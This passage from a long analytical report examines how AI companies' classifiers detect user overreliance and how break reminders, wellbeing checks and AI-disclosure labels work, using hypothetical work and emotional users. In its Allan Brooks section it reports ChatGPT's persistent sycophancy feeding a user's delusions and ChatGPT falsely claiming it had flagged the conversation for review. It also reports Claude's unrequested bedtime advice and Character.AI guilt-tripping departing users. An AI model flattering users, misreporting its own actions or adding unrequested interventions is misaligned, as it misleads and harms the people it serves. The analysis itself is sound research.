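| OpenAI, emotional reliance | Evidence of harm, but only with attachment to the model | All ChatGPT users | Not covered, because she isn't attached | Covered if he is attached to the model alone |
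| Anthropic, Claude's constitution | Evidence that the person wouldn't endorse the reliance on reflection | Users of general Claude models | Reason for concern, but no example like hers | Reason for concern, and an example about emotional support |

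## How classifiers decide which conversations count as overreliance

A rule based on signs of harm only works if the company can find those signs. Assistants handle too many conversations for people to read, so companies use classifiers, which are programs, often language models, that sort messages or conversations into categories. Most published classifiers were built to research how people use ChatGPT and Claude, not to decide when an assistant should speak up. They are still the best public evidence of how a company might detect overreliance, and all of them cover emotional use in more detail than work use.

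### From a conversation to an intervention

The type of use can affect the outcome at any of seven steps.

| Step | What the company does | How the type of use can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Chooses what to look for | "Emotional reliance" gets a category and compulsive coding doesn't |
| Definitions | Writes down what counts | The definition requires attachment, or exempts technical tasks |
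| First filter | Has a cheap model discard conversations that seem irrelevant | The model discards technical conversations |
| Labelling | Has a model answer set questions about what is left | The questions lead the model to look for feelings |
| Aggregation | Combines the labels for each user | One worrying remark disappears among hundreds of messages about code |
| Threshold | Decides how much evidence is enough | Work users need more evidence than emotional users |
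| Action | Sends a message, or does nothing | Owen gets a warning and Karin doesn't, with the same score |

Later steps can't repair mistakes in earlier ones. If the filter discards Karin's conversation, the labelling model never receives it, and lowering the threshold won't recover it.

The threshold still matters for the conversations that remain. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a system in which a language model judges each dialogue five times and the company picks one of three thresholds for combining the answers. Suppose each judgment catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of other dialogues. If the errors are independent, requiring all five judgments to agree catches only 33% of real cases but almost never flags a dialogue wrongly. Requiring three of the five catches 94% and wrongly flags 0.9%, while requiring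 only one catches nearly all real cases but wrongly flags 41% of the others. In practice, repetition helps less because a model that misreads a text once will often misread it again.

The system is designed to detect parasocial relationships (one-sided bonds with a chatbot) and was tested on 30 dialogues written by Claude. It would not flag Karin at any threshold, because her case falls outside that category.

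### The OpenAI and MIT classifiers

Phang and colleagues built 25 classifiers in two tiers to study emotional use of ChatGPT. Five broad ones check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. The other 20 check narrower criteria, and each runs only if at least one of the broad classifiers linked to it returns a "yes". Otherwise the system records a "no" without running it, which saves money because most conversations contain little emotion.

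Twelve of the narrower questions concern the user's messages. They include "Is the user actively seeking emotional support or comfort from the AI assistant?" and "Does the user express a fear of addiction?", as well as whether the user would rather discuss feelings with the chatbot than with people. Six others concern the assistant's messages, such as whether the assistant calls the user "honey", and two concern an exchange between the user and the assistant.

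The filter doesn't explicitly exclude work conversations. "Problematic use" covers signs of compulsive or unhealthy interaction, which could include Karin's coding, but "potentially dependent" means dependence on the model for emotional validation or support. The instructions for every narrower question also describe the task as analysing "the emotional content of chatbot conversations", and require the model to answer "no" if there isn't any. If Karin writes without emotion that she has missed three deadlines, the model could reasonably answer "no" to everything.

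Few of the questions would fit her anyway. None of the 20 is about sleep, missed obligations or failed attempts to cut down. Fear of addiction is relevant to any kind of use, but fear of addiction and loss of control can each occur without the other.

A question about distress when the chatbot is unavailable could produce false alarms among work users, though it too seems neutral. The signs to look for include frustration when the chatbot is slow or is "otherwise failing to serve the user's purpose". A programmer who swears at the assistant because the code still doesn't run might therefore count as dependent.

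Long conversations create another problem. In the version that checks each message separately, one "yes" is enough to flag the whole conversation. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, a conversation of 10 messages has about a 10% chance of a false flag and one of 100 messages has about a 63% chance. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and tested a correction. With *N* messages, *m* of them flagged, the corrected score is the chance that a random sample of *K* messages includes at least one flagged message:

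1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) ÷ C(*N*, *K*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For one flagged message in 100 and a sample of 10, the score is 0.10 instead of 1.

The correction makes sense for measuring how emotional a conversation is, but it would be a poor way to detect harm because a single true remark can matter a lot. If Karin says once in a hundred messages that she has tried twice to stop and failed, the correction would also reduce her score to 0.10. Phang and colleagues report uncorrected scores in their main results.

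A user's score on each classifier is the share of their conversations that trigger it. This also makes overreliance easier to detect in emotional use than in work use. Suppose Owen and Karin have lost the same amount of sleep. Owen talks about his breakup in four of his five conversations and scores 80%, while Karin mentions her lost sleep in one of her 40 coding sessions and scores 2.5%.

The choice of users made work use even harder to detect. The researchers selected heavy users by the number of messages they sent in ChatGPT's voice mode and analysed only their English voice conversations. Someone who types code all night would probably not have entered the sample. The finding that a small number of users account for much of the emotional use therefore does not show how concentrated compulsive work use is.

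Phang and colleagues compared the labels with survey answers from about 400 of the users. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered many of the classifiers more often. This suggests that the classifiers detect emotional closeness, but considering a chatbot a friend is not the same as being harmed by it. The researchers also wrote a second set of 53 classifiers without the first filter, but because of the cost they ran it only on conversations from the randomised trial.

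### Anthropic's definitions of emotional use

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) contains the prompts behind the company's estimate that 2.9% of conversations were emotional. Anthropic first had a model remove conversations whose main purpose was to generate content, which the prompt illustrates with examples such as business analysis, "generating work documents" and cover letters. The prompt keeps conversations about a personal letter to a friend, although both kinds of letter are writing tasks and a person could agonise over either one.

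Anthropic added this filter after a trial run turned up many sample assessment reports and advertisements for coaching businesses. Removing them was reasonable in a study of emotional conversations, because someone who writes an advertisement for a therapist isn't necessarily asking for therapy.

Next, a model assigned each remaining conversation to one or more of six emotional categories, such as counselling, interpersonal advice and companionship, or to "other". Anthropic told the model to put help with technical issues under "other", and excluded conversations labelled only "other" from the study. Coaching counted only if it concerned personal growth, so business advice and technical tasks didn't qualify.

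On 100 conversations, people and Claude agreed 93.9% of the time about content creation and 84.3% of the time about the emotional category. Anthropic also had Claude judge separately whether conversations were emotionally significant, and found that 86% of the significant ones fell into at least one of the six categories. But the sample for this check came only from conversations that had already passed the content filter, so the check can't measure how often people asked for a work document while in severe distress.

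The sample also averaged at most 1.15 conversations per user in any category. Anthropic takes this as evidence that a few heavy users didn't drive the results. In a study of overreliance it would be a weakness, since heavy users are the most likely to overrely, and one conversation can't show that somebody keeps coming back. Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance has the same limitation, because it filtered a million conversations for unique users. It covers more work-related matters, but it measures whether Claude flatters people, not whether they rely on it too much.

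### Anthropic's disempowerment classifiers

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring overreliance. It mainly studies disempowerment, which it defines as a conversation leaving people with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. It also rates four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including "reliance and dependency".

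The initial sample was 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded conversations with little relevance to disempowerment, such as "purely technical tool use", and kept 110,233, or 7.35%. A larger model then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on every measure.

To test the filter, Sharma and colleagues ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The filter discarded 12.07% of the conversations that the larger model rated moderate or severe on at least one measure. That loss seems tolerable given how much the filter saves. But the test counts a conversation as missed only if it meets the larger model's definitions. If the filter and those definitions both leave out compulsive coding, the test can't reveal the omission.

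Sharma and colleagues list "Using AI extensively for technical tasks (coding, research, learning) without emotional dependence" among the examples that don't count as reliance. They also exempt very long sessions on complex tasks, and long emotional conversations if the person has other support and functions normally. They are right that heavy use is not dependence, whatever the subject. But the phrase "without emotional dependence" is a problem, because someone can be unable to stop coding and have no feelings about the AI.

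One example of mild reliance is a medical student who feels strange studying without the AI, which is work use. The moderate and severe examples involve conflict with a boss or family member, anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts, or being unable to make everyday decisions alone. None is about someone who can't stop working on a project.

The model should also rate dependence as more severe when the stakes are higher. Mental health crises count as high stakes, workplace issues as medium, and learning new topics and creative projects as low. This makes sense if the danger is bad advice, since bad advice about suicide does more damage than bad advice about a hobby program. But losing four nights of sleep a week to programming is equally harmful whether the program is for a hobby or a business.

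Sharma and colleagues suggest one key question for judging reliance: "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" The question can detect withdrawal and loss of ability, but it can miss people whose problem arises when the AI is available. For example, if Claude went down at 11 p.m., Karin might be annoyed for ten minutes and then get a full night's sleep.

She does show one sign of severe reliance, which is knowing that the pattern is bad but being unable to stop. If she told the assistant this and the filter kept her conversation, the model could either flag her because of this sign or not flag her because of the exemption for technical tasks.

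The framework also excludes most skill loss. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill is disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Their example of a harmless loss is forgetting how to navigate by the stars once you have GPS. If a programmer could no longer debug without AI, the framework would probably treat that loss as harmless too, though an employer might consider it harmful.

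These choices affect the results. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Removing technical conversations with the filter can only lower the figure for software. Much of the gap is probably real, since fixing a bug rarely involves moral judgments about personal relationships. But these figures measure potential for disempowerment, so they don't show that programmers seldom overuse the assistant.

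The detailed analysis of reliance covers 3,850 conversations that the model rated moderate or severe, equivalent to about one in 390 of the original sample. The model's ratings matched human ratings exactly in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. If an assistant stepped in only at "moderate", a one-level difference could determine whether it said anything to the user about their reliance.

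### OpenAI's estimates of emotional reliance

OpenAI's public figures cover even less of the problem, because they count only emotional reliance. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment. If those users send an average number of messages, about one in five of their messages shows these signs. The share is lower if they send more than average.

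The company warns that these estimates could change materially as its methods improve. It also explains the trade-off between precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (called sensitivity in the earlier calculation). Because such conversations are rare, achieving useful recall requires accepting some false positives.

OpenAI's post gives no figure for precision or recall, and the estimate is hard to interpret without them. If 0.15% is simply the share of users that the system flagged, the true share is

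0.15% × precision ÷ recall.

The true share would be 0.05% if the classifier had a precision of 30% and a recall of 90%, but 0.45% if it had a precision of 90% and a recall of 30%. These precision and recall values are invented to illustrate how much the true share could vary, and OpenAI may already have corrected for classification errors.

The same post reports 71–77% agreement among clinicians. They were judging whether the model's responses were desirable, not which users were too reliant, so this figure doesn't measure the detection system's accuracy. Some of this agreement would also occur by chance. Two clinicians who each approved half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, and if each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, not far below the reported range. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair and acknowledges that experts sometimes disagree.

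OpenAI's safety tests for new models also focus on responses. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations that indicated emotional reliance, its automated grader found that the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. Every test conversation already showed emotional reliance, so a model could get a perfect score and still say nothing to Karin. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it had begun using its new system cards, the safety reports that accompany models, to monitor how well Claude respects users' autonomy. That could matter for work use too, but like OpenAI's tests, it measures how the model behaves, not how many people are overreliant.

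So none of OpenAI's figures can show how many people lose sleep to coding, neglect their families for a side project, stop asking colleagues for help or forget how to do their jobs. The figures also leave out an accountant who trusts a tax answer without checking it, because people can misplace their trust in an assistant without being attached to it.

### What the classifiers found in Allan Brooks's conversations

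A conversation that looks like work can also be dangerous. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian father, became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with ChatGPT's help, according to Wilkins in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*. Brooks began to show signs of neglecting his daily life.

The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler analysed the whole exchange with Brooks's permission. The transcripts ran to more than a million words (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). Over nearly a month, ChatGPT told Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to contact the National Security Agency. Brooks was shaken afterwards and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder (Fortune, 2025).

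Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. According to Futurism, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. Neither label is among the 20 narrower questions in the first set by Phang and colleagues, so both probably come from a later set.

Both labels describe what ChatGPT wrote, which is why they could work on a conversation about mathematics. The classifier can detect that the assistant keeps telling Brooks he is right and exceptional without determining whether he was lonely or doing research.

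To use such labels as an alarm, a company would need to know how often they occur in ordinary conversations, because assistants routinely agree with people. If 60% of harmless messages also counted as unwavering agreement, the 85% figure would be much less striking. The fact that the tools existed also doesn't prove that OpenAI was running them on Brooks's conversations at the time.

Brooks tried to report the problem himself. ChatGPT told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no such ability. When Brooks wrote to the support team, he received a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. He had told the company directly that he had been harmed, which is better evidence than a classifier can provide, but he didn't get a useful response.

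Other cases have also begun with practical matters. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues reviewed 17 cases in news reports of psychosis linked to language models, and in some of them, harmless practical use became pathological (summarised in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). A system that decides early on that a conversation is work, and then stops checking, would miss that change.

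The case is weaker evidence about Karin, who has no delusions and may be using an assistant that criticises her code all night. Detecting her problem requires information about her as well as about how much the assistant agrees with her.

### Karin and Owen in the classifiers

Suppose Karin writes, "I said I'd stop at midnight again. Anyway, why does this test fail?" In another conversation, Owen writes, "I said I'd stop at midnight again. Anyway, why did she leave?" Both messages contain the same evidence of lost control.

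| Classifier | Karin | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues | "Problematic use" may let her past the filter, but few of the later questions fit | Seeking support and sharing problems both fit |
| Anthropic's study of emotional use | Probably "other", and out of the study | Counselling or interpersonal advice |
| Sharma and colleagues | Probably discarded as technical; otherwise the definition of reliance points both ways | Kept, with a rating that depends on how he copes |

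Owen is far more likely to get a label, but the label may have little to do with his lost sleep. The questions about support and personal problems would have applied to him from the first evening. Sharma and colleagues count someone who is heartbroken but still goes out with friends as only mildly vulnerable. That judgment is sensible, and it depends on how well the person is coping. Most of the other labels would show that Owen is sad and talking about it.

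A company that relied on these systems would therefore overlook Karin, and it might respond to Owen's grief without noticing that he had stopped sleeping.

### Signals that could work for any kind of use

A classifier that treated work use and emotional use alike would look directly for lost control and damage. Some of this information appears in conversations. Sharma and colleagues describe some people with severe reliance who kept returning to Claude after saying they meant to act independently, and they mention disrupted sleep in their summaries of highly vulnerable users. The table lists four signals, along with the mistakes and loss of privacy that each could cause.

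| Signal | Likely mistakes | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| The user mentions losing sleep to the assistant | Misses people who don't mention it; may flag jokes, or a new parent who would be awake anyway | A model searches messages for information about health |
| The user has tried to stop and failed | May take "one last question" literally; may need evidence from several sessions | The company keeps a sensitive record for weeks or months |
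| The user has neglected duties | May blame the assistant for a deliberate choice or an impossible workload | The record may include details about employers, children or partners |
| The user is active late on many nights | Flags night-shift workers and travellers; misses people who switch between assistants | No one has to read the messages, but the times show when someone sleeps |

The first three depend on what people choose to say, which could reintroduce unequal treatment. A conversation about a breakup naturally leads to questions about sleep and friends, while a conversation about code may go on all night without either coming up. A classifier using the same questions for both groups would then catch a larger share of harmed emotional users than of harmed work users. If the test in the earlier calculation caught only 20% of harmed work users instead of 60%, it would find 970 of them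 instead of 2,910.

Activity times don't have this problem, but they are hard to measure fairly. To estimate how long people spent with ChatGPT in their trial, Phang and colleagues counted the gap between two messages if it was under a minute and otherwise counted 15 seconds. This was a rough way to compare typed and spoken conversations, and they note that it tends to underestimate. If messages in Owen's chat are 50 seconds apart from 10 p.m. to 3 a.m., this method counts nearly the full five hours. If messages in Karin's chat are ten minutes apart over the same period because she is waiting for a coding agent, it counts about 30 gaps at 15 seconds each, or seven and a half minutes.

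A better measure for this purpose would be the times of the first and last messages the person sends each night. It would have to exclude messages an agent produces while its user is asleep, and it would need the user's local time. Even then, a late night is only a reason to look further, since many people work late and sleep until noon.

User ratings would be a poor substitute for any of these signals. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People can enjoy a conversation that is bad for them. Karin, for example, may be most grateful to the assistant on nights when she stays up too late talking to it.

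Overreliance is a pattern over weeks, so the most informative evidence is also the most intrusive. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations to protect privacy, so one person's chats on four bad nights would have appeared unrelated. Phang and colleagues linked each user's conversations over time. They used automated classifiers to label the conversations and kept only the labels and an internal user identifier. This protects people from having a researcher read their messages, but a stored label such as "has failed to cut down" is itself sensitive, and a false one could stay attached to someone.

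A company could reduce the intrusion by checking activity times first, since they reveal the least. It might then search for statements about sleep, duties or attempts to stop only in the messages of people who are regularly active late at night. This would miss people who overuse the assistant in the afternoon, but it would spare most users from having their messages searched. If the evidence was still unclear, the assistant could ask the user. If Karin replied that she works nights and sleeps until two, the company could delete the flag and wouldn't need to keep a record of her sleep.

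## What break prompts, wellbeing checks and warnings do in practice

Few of the prompts and warnings that users see result from checking for signs of harm. Break reminders are mostly based on time, and when Claude began telling people to go to bed, nobody knew for certain why. Such messages reach many people who don't need them, and there is little evidence that they help people who are struggling.

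### ChatGPT's break reminder

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's pop-up break reminder on 4 August 2025. It has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI said reminders would appear during long sessions and that it would keep adjusting the timing, but it didn't specify how many minutes or messages would trigger one. Users therefore can't tell in advance when a reminder will appear.

Neither button lets users say how they are. Karin and someone happily working on a family tree would probably both press "Keep chatting", so the answer doesn't help OpenAI tell them apart.

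OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long ChatGPT sessions to take a break months before the feature existed, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The suggestion followed a study of emotional use that OpenAI ran with MIT, which found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average. The researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The suggestion was dropped until reports emerged months later of how badly some users had been affected.

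The doubters were right that the trial couldn't show that less time would make anyone better off, because it hadn't assigned people to longer or shorter use. But a pop-up that users can dismiss in a second is easy to test. Instead of waiting, OpenAI could have better answered the objection by showing the pop-up to a random half of its heavy users and comparing the two halves.

The later changes OpenAI has announced are for teenagers. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026), OpenAI said that teens who spend extended time in ChatGPT would now get more frequent reminders, again without saying how frequent. The teen version launched in August also has cues that identify ChatGPT as AI. Both measures apply whatever the teenager is doing, and nearly nine in ten teens on ChatGPT use it in a given week for practical purposes (learning, information, skill-building or productivity).

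Unlike the pop-up, ChatGPT's replies to people who seem emotionally reliant come from the model itself and steer them toward other people.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the MIT lab found that a newer model did much better in simulated mental health crises but still faltered when people expressed feelings of addiction to chatbots. This gap in the replies affects both Karin and Owen, because "I can't stop using this" is about the clearest evidence of harm a user can offer, whatever they use the chatbot for.

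### Limits that users set for themselves

Anthropic lets users set the threshold for its reminders. *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (July 2026) announced the reminders and a dashboard that shows users when they use Claude most and what for. The dashboard also occasionally shows questions, such as what the user would like to keep doing without Claude even if Claude is faster.

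Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* describes two controls, neither of which locks users out of Claude. Users can set a daily amount of time with Claude after which a reminder appears, and they can then stop, snooze the reminder or dismiss it. They can also set quiet hours for particular days. If they open Claude during those hours, they see a reminder that they set the time aside for something else, and they have to choose "Continue" to go on.

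This is still a time trigger, but it avoids much of the paternalism of the others. If Karin or Owen sets quiet hours from midnight, the reminder reflects their own decision. The family historian can leave both controls off.

Quiet hours could also produce unusually good evidence of overreliance. Someone who sets them and then presses "Continue" four nights a week has tried to cut down and failed, and Anthropic could see this without reading the conversations. The evidence would mean the same thing whether the person was writing code or talking about a breakup. Some people would press the button for good reasons, or set the hours on a whim and forget them, so a sensible next step would be to ask whether the hours still suit them. But using the setting this way would turn a private tool into a form of monitoring, and people might stop using it if Anthropic did this without asking them.

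The main weakness is that people have to look for the setting. Those who do are probably already worried about their use or good at managing it. Karin, who thinks each night that she will stop after one more bug, may never open the menu.

It is also unclear how well these controls cover coding. Anthropic lists the web, desktop and mobile apps but doesn't mention Claude Code, its coding agent. The dashboard clearly has a gap. Anthropic's *See your monthly recap* states that the recap skips all activity in Claude Code and in Cowork, an agent for other office tasks, although Anthropic promised in its July announcement to add Cowork soon. Business users on Team and Enterprise plans don't get a recap. If Karin did all her coding in Claude Code, her recap could show little activity for the month. OpenAI's announcements describe the break reminder as part of ChatGPT and don't mention its coding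 product, Codex.

Owen's recap would also leave out what share of his conversations were about his ex, because Anthropic never puts sensitive or distress-related topics at the top of a recap and never gives counts or percentages for them. That is considerate, since few people want to see statistics about their grief. The recap would still show his peak hour, so he could notice if he was using the assistant most at 2 a.m.

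How these tools count time affects how well they work. YouTube has a similar optional reminder, and Google's *Take a break reminder* explains that the timer resets if the viewer closes the app, switches devices or pauses a video for more than 30 minutes. Under the same rule, Karin's long waits for a coding agent would keep resetting the timer. Anthropic's daily total should work better because it adds up time over the day.

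Other companies discourage people from leaving, and a break reminder does little good in an app that also does that. When users tried to delete their accounts, Character.AI told them they would lose "the love that we shared", as Shen and colleagues document.

### Two episodes with Claude

Claude has twice become known for showing unrequested concern about its users, once because of text it received in long conversations and once for reasons that are still unclear.

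In 2025, users noticed a block of instructions appearing in long conversations with Claude, and some posted copies, which may not match Anthropic's wording exactly. Under the posted instructions, Claude should avoid flattery, assess theories critically, and watch for signs that the person may unknowingly be experiencing mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality. If Claude notices such signs, it should share its concern openly and may suggest that the person talk to a professional or someone they trust.

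In this design, the length of the conversation determines when the model receives the instructions, and signs of illness determine whether it should say anything. Neither trigger depends on the type of use. This is a strength because a check reserved for emotional conversations might have missed Allan Brooks's delusion, which grew out of mathematics.

But it is odd to single out long conversations, because many are long for ordinary reasons, such as debugging or editing a thesis. A model that has just read a list of psychiatric symptoms may also be quicker to see them. A programmer who writes "I've been at this for nine hours and I think I've finally cracked it" could sound manic to a reader looking for mania.

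Suppose one in 1,000 long conversations involves someone who is losing touch with reality. The rates in the table are invented, on the assumption that the reminder makes Claude notice more real cases but also raise more mistaken concerns.

| Per 100,000 long conversations | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| People losing touch with reality | 100 | 100 |
| Share of them Claude notices | 50% | 80% |
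| People Claude rightly worries about | 50 | 80 |
| Share of other conversations in which Claude wrongly raises a concern | 0.1% | 1% |
| People Claude wrongly worries about | about 100 | about 999 |

The reminder helps Claude notice 30 more people in serious trouble, but it also leads Claude to reveal doubts about the sanity of about 900 more people. Some would accept that tradeoff because a psychotic episode can end very badly. It would be easier to accept if Claude first responded to an unclear sign with an ordinary question about the work or the person's week, and brought up professional help only if the answer gave more reason to.

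The instructions also missed the more common problem. In the posted copies, Claude should avoid encouraging addiction, but it should look for signs of a break with reality, not for lost sleep or failed attempts to cut down. Karin and Owen could both have continued until 3 a.m. without showing any of those signs of a break with reality.

The second episode looks like the opposite mistake. In May 2026, *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that hundreds of people on Reddit had described Claude doing this over several months. Some users found the advice thoughtful, but others found it annoying, partly because Claude often got the time wrong and suggested sleep in the morning.

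Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the habit a "bit of a character tic" and wrote that the company hoped to fix it in future models. Users had guessed that it was a deliberate wellbeing feature or a trick to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both unlikely, because Claude isn't told how much someone has been using it. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that the model was repeating phrases common in its training data. Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI research lab, suggested that the model may be following a hidden instruction or wrapping up because its context window, the amount of text it can take into account, is nearly full.

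None of these explanations has been confirmed. If the last is right, the advice to sleep depended on how much text the conversation contained, not the time of day. People who paste in long files of code would then have received it most often.

### Why a check without evidence misfires

A message to rest can be correct by luck, as it would be if Claude told Karin to go to bed at 3 a.m. because its context window was full. But she would have received the same advice at 8:30 the previous morning, two minutes after sitting down, and would have learned to ignore it.

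*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), a study of warnings inside chatbot conversations, cites earlier research in which repeated or poorly explained warnings led people to pay less attention. Besides annoying people who are fine, false alarms therefore make those people less likely to heed a later warning that is correct.

Unwarranted messages feel different in work use and emotional use. Karin experiences an unfounded check as an interruption, and perhaps as a judgment on her competence if she has just made a mistake. To Owen, "get some rest" in the middle of a story about his ex may sound impatient. If the message suggests professional help, he may conclude that his ordinary sadness is a symptom.

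Evidence also lets the assistant be more specific. An assistant that has only a timer can say that the user has been chatting for a while, but one that has noticed a broken promise can say, "You wanted to stop at midnight and it's ten past one." That gives Karin something to answer, which "get some rest" mostly doesn't. She can say that she slept until noon, or that she moved the deadline and no longer cares about midnight, and the assistant can drop the subject.

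Even a justified prompt can come at the wrong moment. *FocusBuddy* (2026) describes a virtual pet on a water bottle that prompts desk workers to look after their health. The most common complaint, from 8 of 20 participants, was that prompts arrived while they were concentrating, for example during a presentation or while working on a hard problem. They didn't object to the prompts themselves. The pet looked sad when someone skipped a prompt, and one participant said this made a short delay "feel like a penalty". Participants asked for a snooze without consequences, quiet hours, and a deadline mode that would save prompts for later.

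An assistant can time its message better than a water bottle can. It can tell when Karin's tests have passed, or when Owen has finished a story and is looking for something to say next. If the evidence has built up over weeks, waiting ten minutes for such a pause does little harm, and it gives the user one less reason to dismiss the message unread.

### Whether prompts change what people do

OpenAI hasn't said in its announcements how many people take a break after seeing the pop-up, or whether the break makes them feel better. The closest test of messages inside chatbot conversations, by Elangovan and colleagues, used warnings about the chatbot's behaviour rather than suggestions to take a break.

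One browser extension sends each exchange to a second language model, by default one from a different company than the chatbot's. The second model checks for 14 kinds of problem, including overconfidence, possible invented facts, flattery, and the chatbot presenting itself as having human feelings. If it finds one, the extension puts a small label under the answer but never blocks anything. Users who click the label see an explanation, and the extension highlights the passage that caused the flag where it can.

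In a two-week trial, 45 frequent chatbot users tried the tool. Nearly all reported being more aware of possible harms from AI, and most found the tool clear and not very disruptive. But greater awareness didn't necessarily visibly change how they used chatbots.

This result is discouraging, but the trial was small. A before-and-after comparison of 45 people will usually miss a change smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Giving up AI for two weeks is a far stronger intervention than a label, and it changed loneliness by only 0.10. Prompts could therefore have no effect, or a modest one that a study of this size wouldn't detect.

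The 14 categories suit some kinds of overreliance much better than others. The accountant who pastes an unchecked tax answer into a return might well see a flag for overconfidence or for relying on AI for legal judgments, and it would point to the sentence that needs checking. Karin would see no flag about her nights, because none of the categories covers sleep, time or attempts to stop. Elangovan and colleagues limited the list to problems that a model can detect in a single transcript.

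One participant did report putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how much flattery the chatbot produced. That could be a healthy correction or the loss of a useful outlet, and a study of warnings would have to follow people for longer to tell which.

Stronger interventions might do more. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists designs that researchers have tried or proposed for various kinds of software. One interrupts people after 20 minutes and asks whether they want to exit or continue. Another gradually obscures the screen, or shuts it down, after it detects prolonged use that the person didn't intend.

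Elangovan and colleagues note that interventions with more friction may work better but disrupt people more. The question that appears every 20 minutes would come up about 15 times during Karin's five hours, and about 24 times in an eight-hour day for a colleague who uses the assistant at the office and sleeps well. Prompting everyone that often is hard to justify, though it might be welcome to someone who has asked for it or who has overridden their own limit night after night.

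Shen and colleagues found 79 Reddit entries in which users judged how well an attempt to recover on their own had worked. The most common approach was breaking the habit by simply cutting down or quitting, often by deleting the app. It helped in 13 cases and didn't help in 15. One person had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and kept coming back.

A break prompt is a milder measure than deleting an account, and it tells people to stop without offering anything to do instead. If deletion fails about half the time, a pop-up with a "Keep chatting" button probably won't help many people stop compulsive use, though it could help those who have only lost track of time. The deletion figure comes from Reddit posts, which can't give a real success rate because people who quit easily have less reason to write about it.

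### Telling lonely people that a chatbot isn't human

New York and China require reminders that the user is talking to a machine. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports on a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that criticises such policies. In the paper, a researcher at the university and a colleague argue that the reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. They accept that a reminder can be useful in some contexts if it is worded and timed well.

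A notice that a chatbot isn't a person might do harm by reminding users who already know this that they are alone. For example, it could appear when someone with nobody to call has been talking to the chatbot at midnight and has started to feel a little better.

Most people seem to know when they are talking to an AI. In a persuasion experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 509 participants chatted with an AI without seeing a label. Afterwards, 98% correctly said it was a chatbot, compared with 99% of those who had seen a label, so the label could have changed the answer of only about one person in a hundred. The participants were discussing public policy, and people in love with a companion chatbot might answer differently. Knowing that it's a chatbot also isn't always enough to help people stop using it. One user quoted by Shen and colleagues said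 the hardest part was knowing the chatbot wasn't real and being too used to it to stop.

The experiment also shows that people may pay little attention to these labels. Almost 30% of those who had seen no label falsely remembered seeing one. A different label, which disclosed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, did reduce persuasion, probably because it gave people information they might not have had. Unlike "I am an AI", a reminder such as "You've been here since ten and you said you'd stop at midnight" also gives people information they might not have.

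*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) also raises doubts about telling people that a chatbot has no mind. If the message makes them more sceptical of the chatbot as a companion, they may lose some of the benefit they get from it. For people who never saw it as much of a companion, repeating the message at the start of every conversation and at regular intervals may achieve very little.

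Shen and her co-author Dongwook Yoon take a more favourable view. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports that they suggested reminders within the chat could help, and quotes Shen as saying that some users don't know that chatbots aren't real "because they're so convincing". The New York lawmaker who defended that state's notice argued, more subtly, that people slip into treating a chatbot as human even when they know it isn't. A survey question about what they are talking to wouldn't detect this.

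Neither side has much evidence about the people they disagree about. The critics published an opinion paper, and Shen and Yoon's suggestion comes from an analysis of Reddit posts, not a test of reminders. A trial could settle much of the disagreement by giving lonely users of companion apps either regular reminders or none, then measuring their loneliness and app use after a month.

Until then, it makes more sense to give the reminder to people who seem confused than to everyone on a timer. Similarly, under the posted copies of Claude's 2025 instructions, Claude should step out of character during roleplay if the person seemed unsure what it really was. Someone who asks whether the chatbot will miss them while they sleep may need a truthful answer. Owen, who has always thought of Claude as software, needs to hear about his sleep, and Karin needs to hear about hers.

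### The same trigger with a different response

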